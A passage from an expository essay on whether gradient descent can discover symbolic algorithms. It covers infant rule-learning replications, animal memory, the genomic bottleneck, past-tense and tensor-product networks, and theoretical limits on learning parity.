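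Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes gave their network separate units for the test syllables, froze some of its weights after training and let the rest keep learning during the test. Several other groups built in a way to detect repetition. Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus first tried a recurrent network without one, which did not match the infants. The network succeeded after they added a memory for the last five syllables and a component that checked whether the current syllable was among them. That result fits Marcus's view quite well, since the designers had built in both the memory and the comparison.

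Later networks needed less built-in structure, but they all still relied on some assumptions. In *Pre-Wiring and Pre-Training* (2018), Alhama and Zuidema found that their recurrent network learned fully general identity rules only when it had both a built-in memory for recent inputs and earlier training on a succession of new stimuli. Like the infants, the networks in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* were given only examples of the ABA pattern. They learned to produce ABA sequences, but they needed a modified recurrent design and random or pre-trained vectors for the syllables.

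Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, gave each digit or word its own input unit and made the network share weights. They trained two networks on Marcus's copying task with five-digit strings, using the 16 even numbers for training and the odd ones for testing. The ordinary network copied 12% of the odd numbers correctly, and the one that shared weights across positions copied all of them. Sharing weights across syllables also solved the infant task. They chose which weights to share after analysing each task, so the networks did not have to discover that the positions or syllables were interchangeable.

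### The infant result in larger samples

The networks were rival explanations of a result from three groups of 16 infants. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2019), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, combined 63 experiments on 1,318 infants and found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, which is fairly small. The effect was larger for stimuli that were meaningful to the infants, such as speech and pictures of animals, than for tones or abstract shapes. The spread of statistical results suggested that selective publication could not explain the whole effect.

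Direct attempts to repeat the experiment were less successful. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, tested 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories, using the original study's recordings and the patterns from its second experiment. The infants looked for 6.52 seconds on average when the sentence followed the familiar pattern and 6.60 seconds when it did not. The data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Technical faults affected two of the laboratories, but none of the four found a difference close to the original.

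The largest test, *ManyBabies 3*, involved 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories. It used new stimuli and varied the method between laboratories. It found strong evidence for no effect overall, and no evidence of rule learning in 30 of its 31 samples. Neither age nor hearing more than one language made a significant difference. A follow-up, *Brief Report*, tested 86 of these infants twice, six months apart, and found no evidence of rule learning either time.

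These failures do not prove that infants cannot learn such rules. Looking time is an indirect measure, and in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) conclude from a decade of such projects that the methods have limitations that larger samples alone cannot remove. Geambașu and colleagues suggest that Dutch infants may have needed more than two minutes to get used to English sounds. But the nativist argument relied on the ability appearing before infants had much time to learn it, so it is much weaker without a reliable effect at seven months. Even the infants in the original study had already been listening to speech for seven months.

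Animals can also learn to recognise sameness. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* cites experiments in which bees, pigeons, crows and baboons applied the concepts "same" and "different" to new items. If success in such experiments proves that an animal has symbols, then bees have symbols. But the animals' learning is often slow and imperfect. It can take thousands of trials and improves when the training items are more varied, much as it does in neural networks.

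### Ants, jays and a memory that can be rewritten

C. R. Gallistel and Adam Philip King based a different argument on animal navigation and timing. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), they begin from what an animal has to compute. A desert ant wanders in search of food and then runs almost straight home across bare ground. It finds the way by dead reckoning, which means keeping a running total of its own movements:

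new position = old position + latest movement

An ant's position and each of its movements have a distance and a direction. An ant that has walked 30 metres east and then 40 metres north must run 50 metres, heading about 37 degrees west of south, to return to where it started. It cannot learn this answer by repetition, since it may never take the same route again. It needs a register to keep a running total of its movements.

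Scrub jays need to store information for longer. They hide food in many places and later search according to what they hid, where they hid it and how long ago. Once jays have learned that worms rot, they look for worms after a few hours but for peanuts after several days. A jay must therefore keep a record of a single event and combine it with the current time in a calculation it could not have foreseen when it hid the food.

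The usual theory is that the brain stores experience in the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. Gallistel and King think this is poorly suited to the memory that ants and jays need. A synapse's strength combines the effects of many experiences. Ten weak pairings of a sound with food might leave it as strong as three powerful ones, so a later computation could not recover the number of pairings or the interval between sound and food. They conclude that the brain must have some other way to store a quantity and read it back, possibly in molecules inside neurons.

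The main reply from neuroscience is that groups of neurons can store what a single synapse cannot. Neurons that excite one another in a loop can hold a value in their continuing activity, and new signals can change that value without altering any synapse. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from a ring of neurons in the fruit fly's brain. A patch of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned, and kept tracking the fly's heading in the dark. For longer storage, the strengths of many synapses together can preserve details that no single synapse does.

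The reply works better for the ant than for the jay, because neural activity drifts and dies away and so cannot preserve the location of a nut for months. Neuroscientists have also not settled how synapses would record an exact time after one event. For dead reckoning, Gallistel and King work through a network that uses looping activity as its memory and lookup tables for addition, although they doubt that brains work this way. If the ant's register is a loop of activity, an ordinary recurrent network can represent it. The argument from navigation shows that animals need a register, but not whether genes or learning put it there.

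### A genome too small for a wiring list

Many animals are competent almost from birth. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of spiders that build webs, whales that swim and monkeys that fear snakes. Genes must encode much of what these abilities require, but in animals with large brains they cannot specify every neural connection.

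The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A table with one bit for every possible connection needs 302 × 302, or about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold around 200 million. The human genome is only about ten times larger, while the cortex has some 10^10 neurons. Identifying one of these neurons takes about 33 bits, so if each neuron makes 3,000 connections, the full list of connections needs around 10^15 bits. Koulakov and colleagues reach the same estimate, which exceeds the genome's capacity by five or six orders of magnitude. Anthony Zador, one of those colleagues, named this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in 2019.

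The genome must therefore contain rules for growing connections. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" fits in a few bits and can wire a grid of any size. Other rules connect cells by matching molecular tags on their surfaces, as the neurobiologist Roger Sperry proposed in 1963. A rule that builds one small register circuit and repeats it thousands of times would easily fit in the genome, and so would a rule that builds a general learning circuit. The size of the genome rules out a large innate table of facts, but it is compatible with either innate or learned registers.

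Koulakov and colleagues simulated the bottleneck with two networks. A large one performed a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. A much smaller one represented the genome: given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, it produced the weight of the connection between them. Gradient descent trained the large network on the task and then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. These approximate weights became the large network's starting point for another round. The aim was to make the following quantity as small as possible:

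J = E₀ + γH

Here E₀ is the large network's error before it is trained itself, H is the complexity of the genome network, and γ is the weight given to complexity. In practice, the researchers kept the genome network's size constant and reduced E₀.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
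| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% in each case, so a very short description can encode most of an ability. A network that started with compressed knowledge of digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights, but compressed knowledge from the harder photograph task did transfer to other data.

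None of these tasks involves variables or registers, so the simulations do not show that symbolic machinery would compress equally well. They are also an awkward example of innateness for nativists, because everything in the simulated genome came from gradient descent on labelled pictures. The researchers used gradient descent in place of evolution because it was faster.

### From evolution to engineering

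Evolution has no designer. Mutation and recombination produce variants, and those that leave more offspring become more common. If infants or ants have innate registers, this process produced them, which would be evidence against the claim that such parts need an engineer. It would not show that gradient descent can find them too, because evolution and gradient descent search in different ways.

In Marcus's copying network, gradient descent never changes the weight needed for the last digit, but a random mutation could. Selection would reliably preserve that change only if it helped, and it could not help a lineage that never encountered a 1 in the last place. Part of evolution's advantage therefore comes from its more varied data, since millions of lives in different surroundings will include cases that a single life does not. Evolution can also change the wiring plan and the learning rule,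 which ordinary training leaves fixed.

Innate abilities do suggest that one lifetime's learning was not enough, but it may only have been too slow. Koulakov and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of survival:

p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

where p(t) is the chance that an animal is still alive at time t, c(t) is the share of its responses that are correct, and α sets how dangerous mistakes are. If α is 0.1, an animal that is right 10% of the time has a 9% chance of dying at each step, while one that is right 94% of the time has a 0.6% chance. Over several dozen simulated generations, animals with good innate performance replaced those that relied on learning. The learners could have mastered the task, but too many died first.

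A network in training does not face this danger, and its developers can give it far more examples than any animal meets. Long training might therefore provide some of what evolution provided for animals, although whether knowledge carried over from earlier training counts as built in is a separate dispute. Evolution may not have supplied symbols, which some connectionists believe are a cultural invention. If it did, it took an enormous number of lives to find them, and nobody knows how much of that search training would have to repeat. An engineer who already knows how to make a register may find it easier to build one in than to train a network until it develops one.

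## The connectionist case that symbolic structure is learned

Connectionists doubt that evolution or an engineer had to supply symbols. They think a general-purpose network can learn to do what symbols do, but they disagree about what the trained network contains. Some expect it to contain no rules, even though rules can describe its behaviour. Others regard symbol use as a skill that people and machines learn from a culture that uses symbols. Paul Smolensky and his colleagues expect the network to contain real symbolic structure in the form of continuous vectors.

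### The past tense without rules

Young children learning English often say "came" correctly, then start saying "comed" or "camed", and later return to "came". In the middle stage they also add *-ed* to invented verbs, which linguists took as a sign that they had learned a rule. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland explained the same facts with a network that contained no rule. They compared it to a honeycomb, where a rule can describe the regular cells even though the wax contains no rule and the cells form because balls of wax press against one another.

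Their network had 460 input units for a verb's root and 460 output units for its past tense, with every input connected to every output, for a total of 211,600 connections. It had no hidden units and did not use backpropagation. Whenever an output unit was wrong, an older learning rule raised or lowered its connections from the active inputs by a small fixed amount. Each unit stood for a combination of features in three neighbouring sounds, so the network represented "came" as an unordered set of the overlapping triples start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end.

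Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes they added 410 more, most of them regular, and continued for another 190 passes. Performance on the irregular verbs fell immediately. For about 20 passes the network favoured forms such as "gived" over "gave", as children do, before its performance recovered.

Rumelhart and McClelland then tested their network on 72 regular verbs it had not seen before. It gave only the correct past tense for 48, the correct form and another form for 12, only wrong forms for 6, and no clear answer for 6. A child might make some of its mistakes, such as "dripted", but not others, such as "membled" for "mailed". It gave both "clinged" and "clung" for "cling", so one set of connections handled both regular and irregular verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child need not work out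 what the rules are, or even that there are any. Marcus later attacked this view, known as eliminative connectionism.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

Two years later the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince showed, in *On Language and Connectionism*, that the model's code of triples could not represent some words. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight". Both break down into the same set of triples, so the network cannot distinguish them. The code also cannot express "add *d* to the end", so to get from "kill" to "killed" the network must replace the final triple with two others. The network can reverse a word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it can copy one, yet no human language has such a rule.

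They also pointed out that English uses the three endings heard in "kicked", "slugged" and "patted" outside the past tense, for example in "hooked", "long-nosed" and "one-handed". A mechanism that turns roots directly into past tenses does not capture this wider pattern.

Pinker and Prince also rejected the model's account of children's errors. The network began to overuse *-ed* just when Rumelhart and McClelland raised the share of regular verbs in its vocabulary from 20% to 80% in a single step. They admitted that this was more abrupt than anything a child experiences, but noted that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point. The timing of the errors therefore depended a good deal on the training schedule.

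Many of these objections concern the code, which people designed, rather than what the network learned. Pinker and Prince thought a network that represents a word as an unordered set of features needs some code of this kind. Recurrent networks and transformers do not need one because they have information about order. In a later exchange with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Pinker and Prince said they had never claimed that such networks could not learn the past-tense rule in principle. They were asking which theory of human psychology is true.

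Connectionists replied that children do not behave as if they had acquired a rule. Children acquire the regular past tense gradually, and a verb's sound and meaning affect how they use it. According to McClelland and Patterson, the rule theory predicts instead that children acquire it suddenly and apply it regardless of sound or meaning. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won the debate, although language research had absorbed the main ideas of the past-tense network. A win for either side would not settle whether training can produce registers or addressable memories, because the network turned one fixed pattern into another and never had to store a value and read it back.

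### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published an argument that does not depend on the details of any network. People who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", a property of thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. A symbol system accounts for systematicity because it builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rule. A network might learn one sentence and not the other, depending on its training, so the fact that the mind is a network does not explain why thought is systematic.

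Suppose instead that the network represents dogs, cats and chasing separately and processes these representations according to how they fit together. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that such a network merely implements a symbol system, and that the explanation lies in the symbols. On their view, connectionism offers no new theory of thought in either case. Similarly, Prince and Pinker (1988) argued that connectionists had to choose between defending the specific predictions of simple networks and appealing to universal devices that "can explain nothing without an appeal to the rules" they implement.

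Griffiths and colleagues describe two common replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Specialised networks can be more systematic than the two allowed, and people are less systematic than they claimed. In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen (2026) notes that adults who have just been taught something new may follow the systematic pattern only 70% to 90% of the time. This counts against the idea that thought is perfectly systematic, but connectionists still have to explain why people are systematic as often as they are.

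Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain human thought, and for that purpose a network that implements symbols is only hardware. The question here is whether training can discover symbolic algorithms, so an implementation would count as success if training built it. For example, a network trained only on sums and their answers would succeed if it developed a carry register and a digit table, even if the result were "mere" implementation.

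### Binding words to roles with vectors

Smolensky accepts much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn say about thought. In *Neurocompositional computing* (2022), Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues agree that thought is compositional, meaning that people understand a whole by combining their understanding of its parts. They also hold that the brain encodes information in continuous activity. Continuity lets a network extend what it has learned about "lock" to "fasten", because the two words have similar vectors. Compositional structure lets a reader work out "lockable" from "lock". They argue against simply attaching a symbolic module to a network, because in language the same representation has to be both structured and continuous.

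Smolensky's way of combining the two is the tensor product, which he published in 1990. Each role in a sentence has a vector, and so does each word that can fill it. To bind a word to a role, the network multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. It then adds the bindings together. In this small example, "dog" is (2, 1), "man" is (1, 3), the role of biter is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of bitten is (0.8, −0.6). Four units can then represent "dog bites man":

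| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" as biter | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "Man" as bitten | 0.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 | −1.8 |
| Whole sentence | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

The network can recover the dog even though no single unit stands for it. To find the biter, it multiplies unit 1 by 0.6 and unit 2 by 0.8 and adds the results, which gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The same calculation on units 3 and 4 gives 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. Together these form (2, 1), the vector for "dog". Using 0.8 and −0.6 instead gives (1, 3), the vector for "man". "Man bites dog" produces a different pattern, (2.2, −0.4, 2.6, 1.8), whereas adding the two word vectors without roles would give (3, 4) for both sentences. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles.

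The same weights recover the biter whoever it is. They would recover the vector (7, −4) equally well, so recovering the biter is an operation over variables, and the four units work like a pair of registers. The drawback is that larger vectors require many more units. If each word vector and each role vector has 100 numbers, a sentence needs 10,000 units.

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the vector for "dog" is not actually present in the sum the way a written word is present in a sentence, and so cannot cause anything. This test seems too strict for a computation, because one layer of fixed weights can extract the vector exactly, and later layers can then act on it.

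To test whether such structure helps, Smolensky and colleagues trained networks to copy sequences of five digits. They held out for testing every sequence in which a digit matched its position, such as a 4 in fourth place. An older recurrent network did worst, a transformer did better, and a transformer with added tensor-product machinery did best and needed the least data. The structure helped, but people designed it, so the result supports the nativists' view of what training can discover at least as much as the connectionists'.

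### Symbol use as a learned skill

Browning and LeCun describe symbols as cultural inventions. In their view, human ancestors developed words, maps and rituals over the last two million years to coordinate their activities. A child first learns to carry digits on paper and later does it mentally, so the child's mental symbols come from practice with written ones. A network could learn in the same way from text.

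Geoffrey Hinton reportedly wants a network to use symbols correctly in the world but does not require it to manipulate symbols internally. His position is therefore hard to refute by inspecting a network and finding no registers. A network could also meet his standard without having discovered a symbolic algorithm.

Browning and LeCun have a practical objection to building symbols in. A module that handles discrete symbols has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so it does not fit into a network trained that way. It could also become a bottleneck for all reasoning. They acknowledge that the networks of 2022 were unreliable. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle, or put the harness on the squirrel. Marcus took such failures of variable binding as evidence of missing machinery, while Browning and LeCun compared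 them to earlier obstacles that researchers had overcome. That history is a good reason not to call the limit permanent, but it does not show how a network would learn to bind variables.

The two sides agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Browning and LeCun say that everyone working in deep learning accepts that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. Like Marcus, Browning and LeCun deny that making networks bigger will be enough, and they would let research on hybrid systems continue. Marcus accepts that a system might learn symbol manipulation.

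Griffiths and colleagues partly reconcile the symbolic and connectionist views by arguing that symbols describe the problem a mind has to solve, while neural networks may describe how the mind solves it. Grammar, computer code and mathematics are symbolic systems, and a network that learns from them learns to approximate them. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. But Griffiths and colleagues stress that networks show such abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems generated. Networks also need far more data than people do, trillions of words compared with the 10 million to 100 million that a person hears or reads while learning a language. Some of that training text consists of worked solutions, which are close to execution traces, so a language model's success is weaker evidence about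 what input-output training can achieve than it first seems.

### Why training might find an algorithm

Connectionists have several reasons to expect a network trained on symbolic data to do more than memorise cases. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, points out that researchers can now train systems for language, images and games by gradually correcting errors, because they found ways to turn each task into predictions that can be scored. He thinks this undermines an old argument for innate knowledge, which held that no learning process was powerful enough to do without it. He adds that what such training produces "is not itself associationist", so learning by small adjustments need not produce a mind made of simple associations.

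Rothschild adds that much of the success depends on architecture, and that deep networks still do not recover Newton's laws from extensive observations of moving bodies. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, point out that connectionists before about 2010 built models to explore ideas about the mind, while many since then have aimed at accurate prediction. A network's good performance is therefore not automatically evidence for Rumelhart and McClelland's claims about children.

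Many researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks suspect that deep learning amounts to program synthesis, a search for short programs that explain the data. The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It weights every program that reproduces the data by 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. No computer can do this exactly, but the hypothesis is that gradient descent finds similar solutions by a different method.

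Addition shows why training might produce a short program instead of memorised answers. A network that memorised 100,000 sums of numbers below 1,000 would have to store about 11 bits per answer, or 1.1 million bits. The 200-entry digit table takes fewer than 900 bits, plus a short procedure for using it. The same table would still work for ten times as many sums, while the list of memorised answers would grow tenfold. Many training methods also penalise large weights, which can favour one circuit that serves every example over thousands of separately memorised answers.

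However, a large network has room for the long list, and gradient descent does not measure how many bits a solution takes. The argument therefore depends on evidence that training favours simple solutions even when the network has room for complicated ones. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained the same image network on correct labels and on random ones. It fitted both sets almost perfectly, but did well on new images only after training on the correct labels. It could have memorised the correct labels too, so something other than limited capacity must have led it to a solution that generalised.

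One possible explanation is that simple functions take up more of the space that training searches. If a function needs only half of a network's units, the weights leading into the other half can take almost any value without changing the output. Many more settings of the weights therefore compute that function than compute a function that needs every unit. A search that starts at random is more likely to end up at a function that many settings compute, but that function may not be a useful algorithm.

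Large and varied data can also rule out shortcuts. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer in 99% of cases. The chance that it fits 100 random examples is 37%, but for 1,000 examples it is about 1 in 23,000. More examples do not help if they never include the exceptions, as when Marcus trained his copying network only on even numbers. A network can also keep a shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

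Even if training prefers simple solutions, a solution that is simple for a network may not be simple for a programmer. The school method of addition is short because it repeats one step for every column. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot repeat a step indefinitely before it produces a token. Another method may suit it better, and researchers who examined the internals of small trained networks have found methods that are not taught in schools.

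Supporters of the program-synthesis view acknowledge two deeper problems. The first is that programs are discrete and weights are continuous. If a network's weights change gradually from a setting that computes one program to a setting that computes another, its behaviour changes smoothly, and there is no obvious point at which the first program becomes the second. Nobody has yet given a general definition of the program in a set of weights. The second problem is that nobody has fully explained why gradient descent should find short programs, when the known ways of searching for them directly take exponentially long.

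### New results in mathematics

In 2026, language models disproved two well-known conjectures. The Jacobian conjecture, about which polynomial functions have polynomial inverses, had been open for almost 90 years. The unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, had been open for about 80. Both results came from general-purpose models that nobody had designed specifically for mathematics.

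Lampinen argues for a view that connectionists set out in 1986. In this view, people are good at recognising patterns and poor at formal logic, so they write symbols down and break a hard problem into steps they can see how to take. With practice they learn to do some of this in their heads, though never perfectly. In one of Lampinen's experiments, people worked through examples from group theory, a branch of algebra, and then scored close to chance on questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians also publish flawed proofs, which would be surprising if their reasoning ran on a built-in symbol system.

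He finds further support in results from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system performed at silver-medal level. It reasoned in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and people had to translate the problems for it. The following year, a system that worked entirely in ordinary language reached gold-medal level. Gold-medal performance therefore didn't require strict formal steps, but removing them may not have caused the improvement, because the underlying models also changed that year.

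These achievements refute the claim that networks trained by gradient descent are good only for perception. We learn much less from them about the weights. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a formula that anyone can check, so it is correct however the model found it. The models also wrote long chains of text, which can serve as external memory, so a model could reach the same proof with a register in its text or in the network's own activity. Lampinen thinks the models probably wrote equations and perhaps programs too. He considers such tools irrelevant to whether the intelligence behind a proof is symbolic, just as they are when a mathematician uses them. Marcus, however, counts tool-using models as hybrids.

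## Whether input-output examples give gradient descent enough to go on

In Marcus's copying experiment, gradient descent had no slope to follow toward copying a final 1, because no training string ended in 1. Connectionists can reply that better data would fill this gap. A task called parity tests that reply, because gradient descent can fail at it even when the examples cover all possible inputs evenly.

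The parity of a bit string is odd if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and even otherwise. A program can compute it with a one-bit register that starts at 0 and flips at every 1. Parity is part of binary addition, where each digit of the sum is 1 exactly when the two digits being added and the carry contain an odd number of 1s.

### Eight cases without a partial clue

With three bits there are eight cases:

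| A | B | C | Number of 1s | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | even |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | odd |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | even |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | odd |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | even |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | even |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | odd |

Two of the four rows with A = 1 are odd and two are even, and the same is true of the rows with A = 0. Knowing only A therefore does not help a learner guess the answer, and neither does knowing only B or only C. Knowing two bits does not help either. If A is 1 and B is 0, one of the two remaining rows is odd and the other is even, and every other setting of any pair gives the same split. Only all three bits together determine the answer. Gradient descent works by small improvements, but a learner that uses just one or two of the bits does no better than guessing.

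In the harder version of the task, the learner receives strings of n bits, each with the parity of the same subset of bits, but isn't told which subset. There are 2^n possible subsets. Suppose the true subset is bits A and B, and the learner tries A and C. The two parities agree whenever B equals C, which happens half the time. A guess with one correct bit therefore scores 50%, the same as a guess with none.

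The examples still contain enough information to identify the hidden subset. Let a be 1 if A belongs to the subset and 0 if it does not, and define b and c in the same way. Suppose 110 is labeled odd, and 011 and 111 are labeled even. Then a + b is odd, while b + c and a + b + c are even. Since a + b is odd and a + b + c is even, c must be 1, so b is 1 and a is 0. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the subset quickly for any number of bits, n, using only slightly more than n random examples.

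### Why the gradient hardly depends on the hidden subset

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that the gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is the true one. Let h(x) be the right answer for input x, coded as +1 for even and −1 for odd, and let p(x) be the network's output. The error is ½(p(x) − h(x))², averaged over all inputs. For any one weight, the slope of this error is

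average of p(x) × g(x) − average of h(x) × g(x)

where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The first average does not involve h, so it is the same for every subset. Only the second average, which is the correlation between h and g, carries any information about the hidden subset.

No single function g can correlate strongly with many parities at once. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, as in the example of A and B against A and C, so they behave like directions at right angles. The squares of g's correlations with all 2^n parities therefore add up to no more than the average of g². Dividing by the number of parities and adding up the results for all the weights gives the theorem:

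variance of the gradient across subsets ≤ G² / 2^n

Here G² is an upper bound on the average squared length of the vector of all the g's. With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically no larger than G/32,768. With 100 bits, the limit is about G/10^15, whereas ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits.

The theorem holds for any differentiable network, whatever its architecture, if the error is of a standard kind and the possible targets are uncorrelated with one another. A larger network may have a larger G, but G would have to grow exponentially with n to make up for the shrinking signal.

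Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues confirmed the problem with a network that had 10n hidden units, more than enough to represent any of the parities. Accuracy fell as n grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. Training failed because the gradient contained almost no information, not because of the local minima that Rumelhart and colleagues had worried about.

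Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, ran a similar test with pictures. Each picture was a grid of 169 squares, every one black or white at random, and the network was trained to classify the number of black squares as odd or even. It memorised the answers for all 1,000 training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would need far fewer pictures to find the rule.

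The difficulty depends on the learner not knowing which bits matter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of a whole string. Because the network reuses its weights at every step, it only has to learn to flip the stored bit at every 1.

### Learning from averages

The same limit applies to a much wider group of methods. In 1998, Michael Kearns described learning algorithms that can use only statistical queries, not individual examples. Each query returns the average of some function of the input and the answer, such as how often the answer is odd when A is 1, and the result may be off by up to a set tolerance. A gradient averaged over many examples is a list of such averages, one for each weight.

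Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, gives the main theorem, which Avrim Blum and five colleagues proved in 1994. Let d be the largest number such that the class of possible targets contains d functions whose correlations with one another are all at most 1/d. If the tolerance is never smaller than τ, a learner needs at least

(dτ² − 1) / 2

queries to learn the class with accuracy τ, where guessing counts as 0. The parities of n bits are all uncorrelated, so d is 2^n. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, the learner needs about 6 × 10^23 queries.

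Reyzin's proof for queries that measure only correlation shows where this number comes from. A query can correlate noticeably with only a few of the candidates. A reply of 0 is within the tolerance for all the others, so it rules out only those few. In this example, each such reply eliminates at most about two million of the 10^30 subsets. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarises the result, a learner must either make exponentially many queries or get exponentially precise replies.

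### Single examples and designed starting weights

The limit does not apply to Gaussian elimination, because it uses individual examples. In principle, gradient descent can also avoid the limit if it updates the weights after every example (stochastic gradient descent) instead of averaging over a large batch.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved both positive and negative results. Their negative theorem shows that, for large n, gradient descent that averages over all possible inputs fails to learn random parities in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, even if the random noise in its updates has a variance as small as 2^(−n/10). The network can start from any weights and have any size that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, but the theorem assumes limits on the learning rate and the size of the gradients. The result is stronger in one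 way than some earlier results because it requires only random noise. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that an earlier theorem holds only if an adversary chooses the errors in the gradient, and that rounding errors in a computer are not adversarial.

Their positive theorem concerns stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. If any algorithm can learn a class of functions from a polynomial number of examples in polynomial time, then some network of polynomial size can learn it almost as accurately by stochastic gradient descent. The network has to start from specially designed weights, but these do not depend on which function in the class is the target. Stochastic gradient descent can therefore learn parities, even with a small amount of noise.

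The network succeeds because its starting weights already encode an algorithm. Some of the weights serve as memory, and each example changes them much as a computer writes to its memory. Gradient steps make these changes, but the designer decides what to write and how to use it. This supports the connectionists' claims that gradient descent can learn anything that can be learned efficiently and that one general-purpose set of starting weights can serve for many tasks. It also supports the nativists, because those weights contain a working computer that somebody designed.

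Practitioners normally start from random weights. Abbe and Sandon proved that even training on one example at a time fails to learn parity if enough random noise disturbs both the starting weights and the updates, the learning rate is small, and the network's slopes stay within limits. They conjectured that random starting weights alone would cause failure.

Batch size and numerical precision determine how much information about each example the gradient retains. In a batch of b examples, each one contributes 1/b of the average gradient, so arithmetic that can resolve much smaller differences may preserve its details. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that stochastic gradient descent can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples if the rounding error multiplied by b is small enough. With coarser arithmetic or larger batches, it is no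 more powerful than learning from statistical queries. These theorems describe what is possible with the best network and starting weights, and an ordinary network may fall far short of that.

### Hidden progress on small parities

Ordinary training can learn parity when only a few bits matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to find the parity of 2, 3 or 4 hidden bits among 10, 20 or 30. They tried 15 network designs with several kinds of random starting weights and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every setting, at least a fifth of the runs with a suitable learning rate reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. Transformers also succeeded, though less reliably with small batches.

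The error usually stayed near the level of guessing for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the weights had been moving steadily in the right direction while the error stayed flat. Two other results also suggest that training was not searching at random for the right bits. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but none of a million runs did, and the time to success depended much more on the starting weights than on the particular examples.

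In a small example, the input is five bits coded as +1 or −1, and the right answer is A × B, the product of two bits that the network must identify. One hidden unit has five equal positive weights and switches on when most of the bits are +1. For each weight, the size of the slope is the correlation between two quantities: the answer multiplied by that weight's bit, and whether the unit is on. For A, the product is A × B × A, which equals B, and a majority of five bits correlates quite well with any one of them. For C, the product is A × B × C, which correlates less well with the majority. The slopes are 3/16 for A and B and 1/16, with the opposite sign, for the other three bits. A single precise gradient is therefore enough to identify A and B, although the unit cannot compute their parity.

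The difference shrinks quickly as more bits matter. With k hidden bits among n, measuring it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. For 100 bits, this is about 100 examples for a hidden pair, a million for four bits and ten billion for six. Barak and colleagues' experiments came close to the limit for statistical queries, which also grows as n to a power proportional to k, but their results scaled worse than this on larger problems. Making the networks larger sped up learning only up to a point. Their proof for standard two-layer networks needs special starting weights and very large batches, so it does not explain all their successes.

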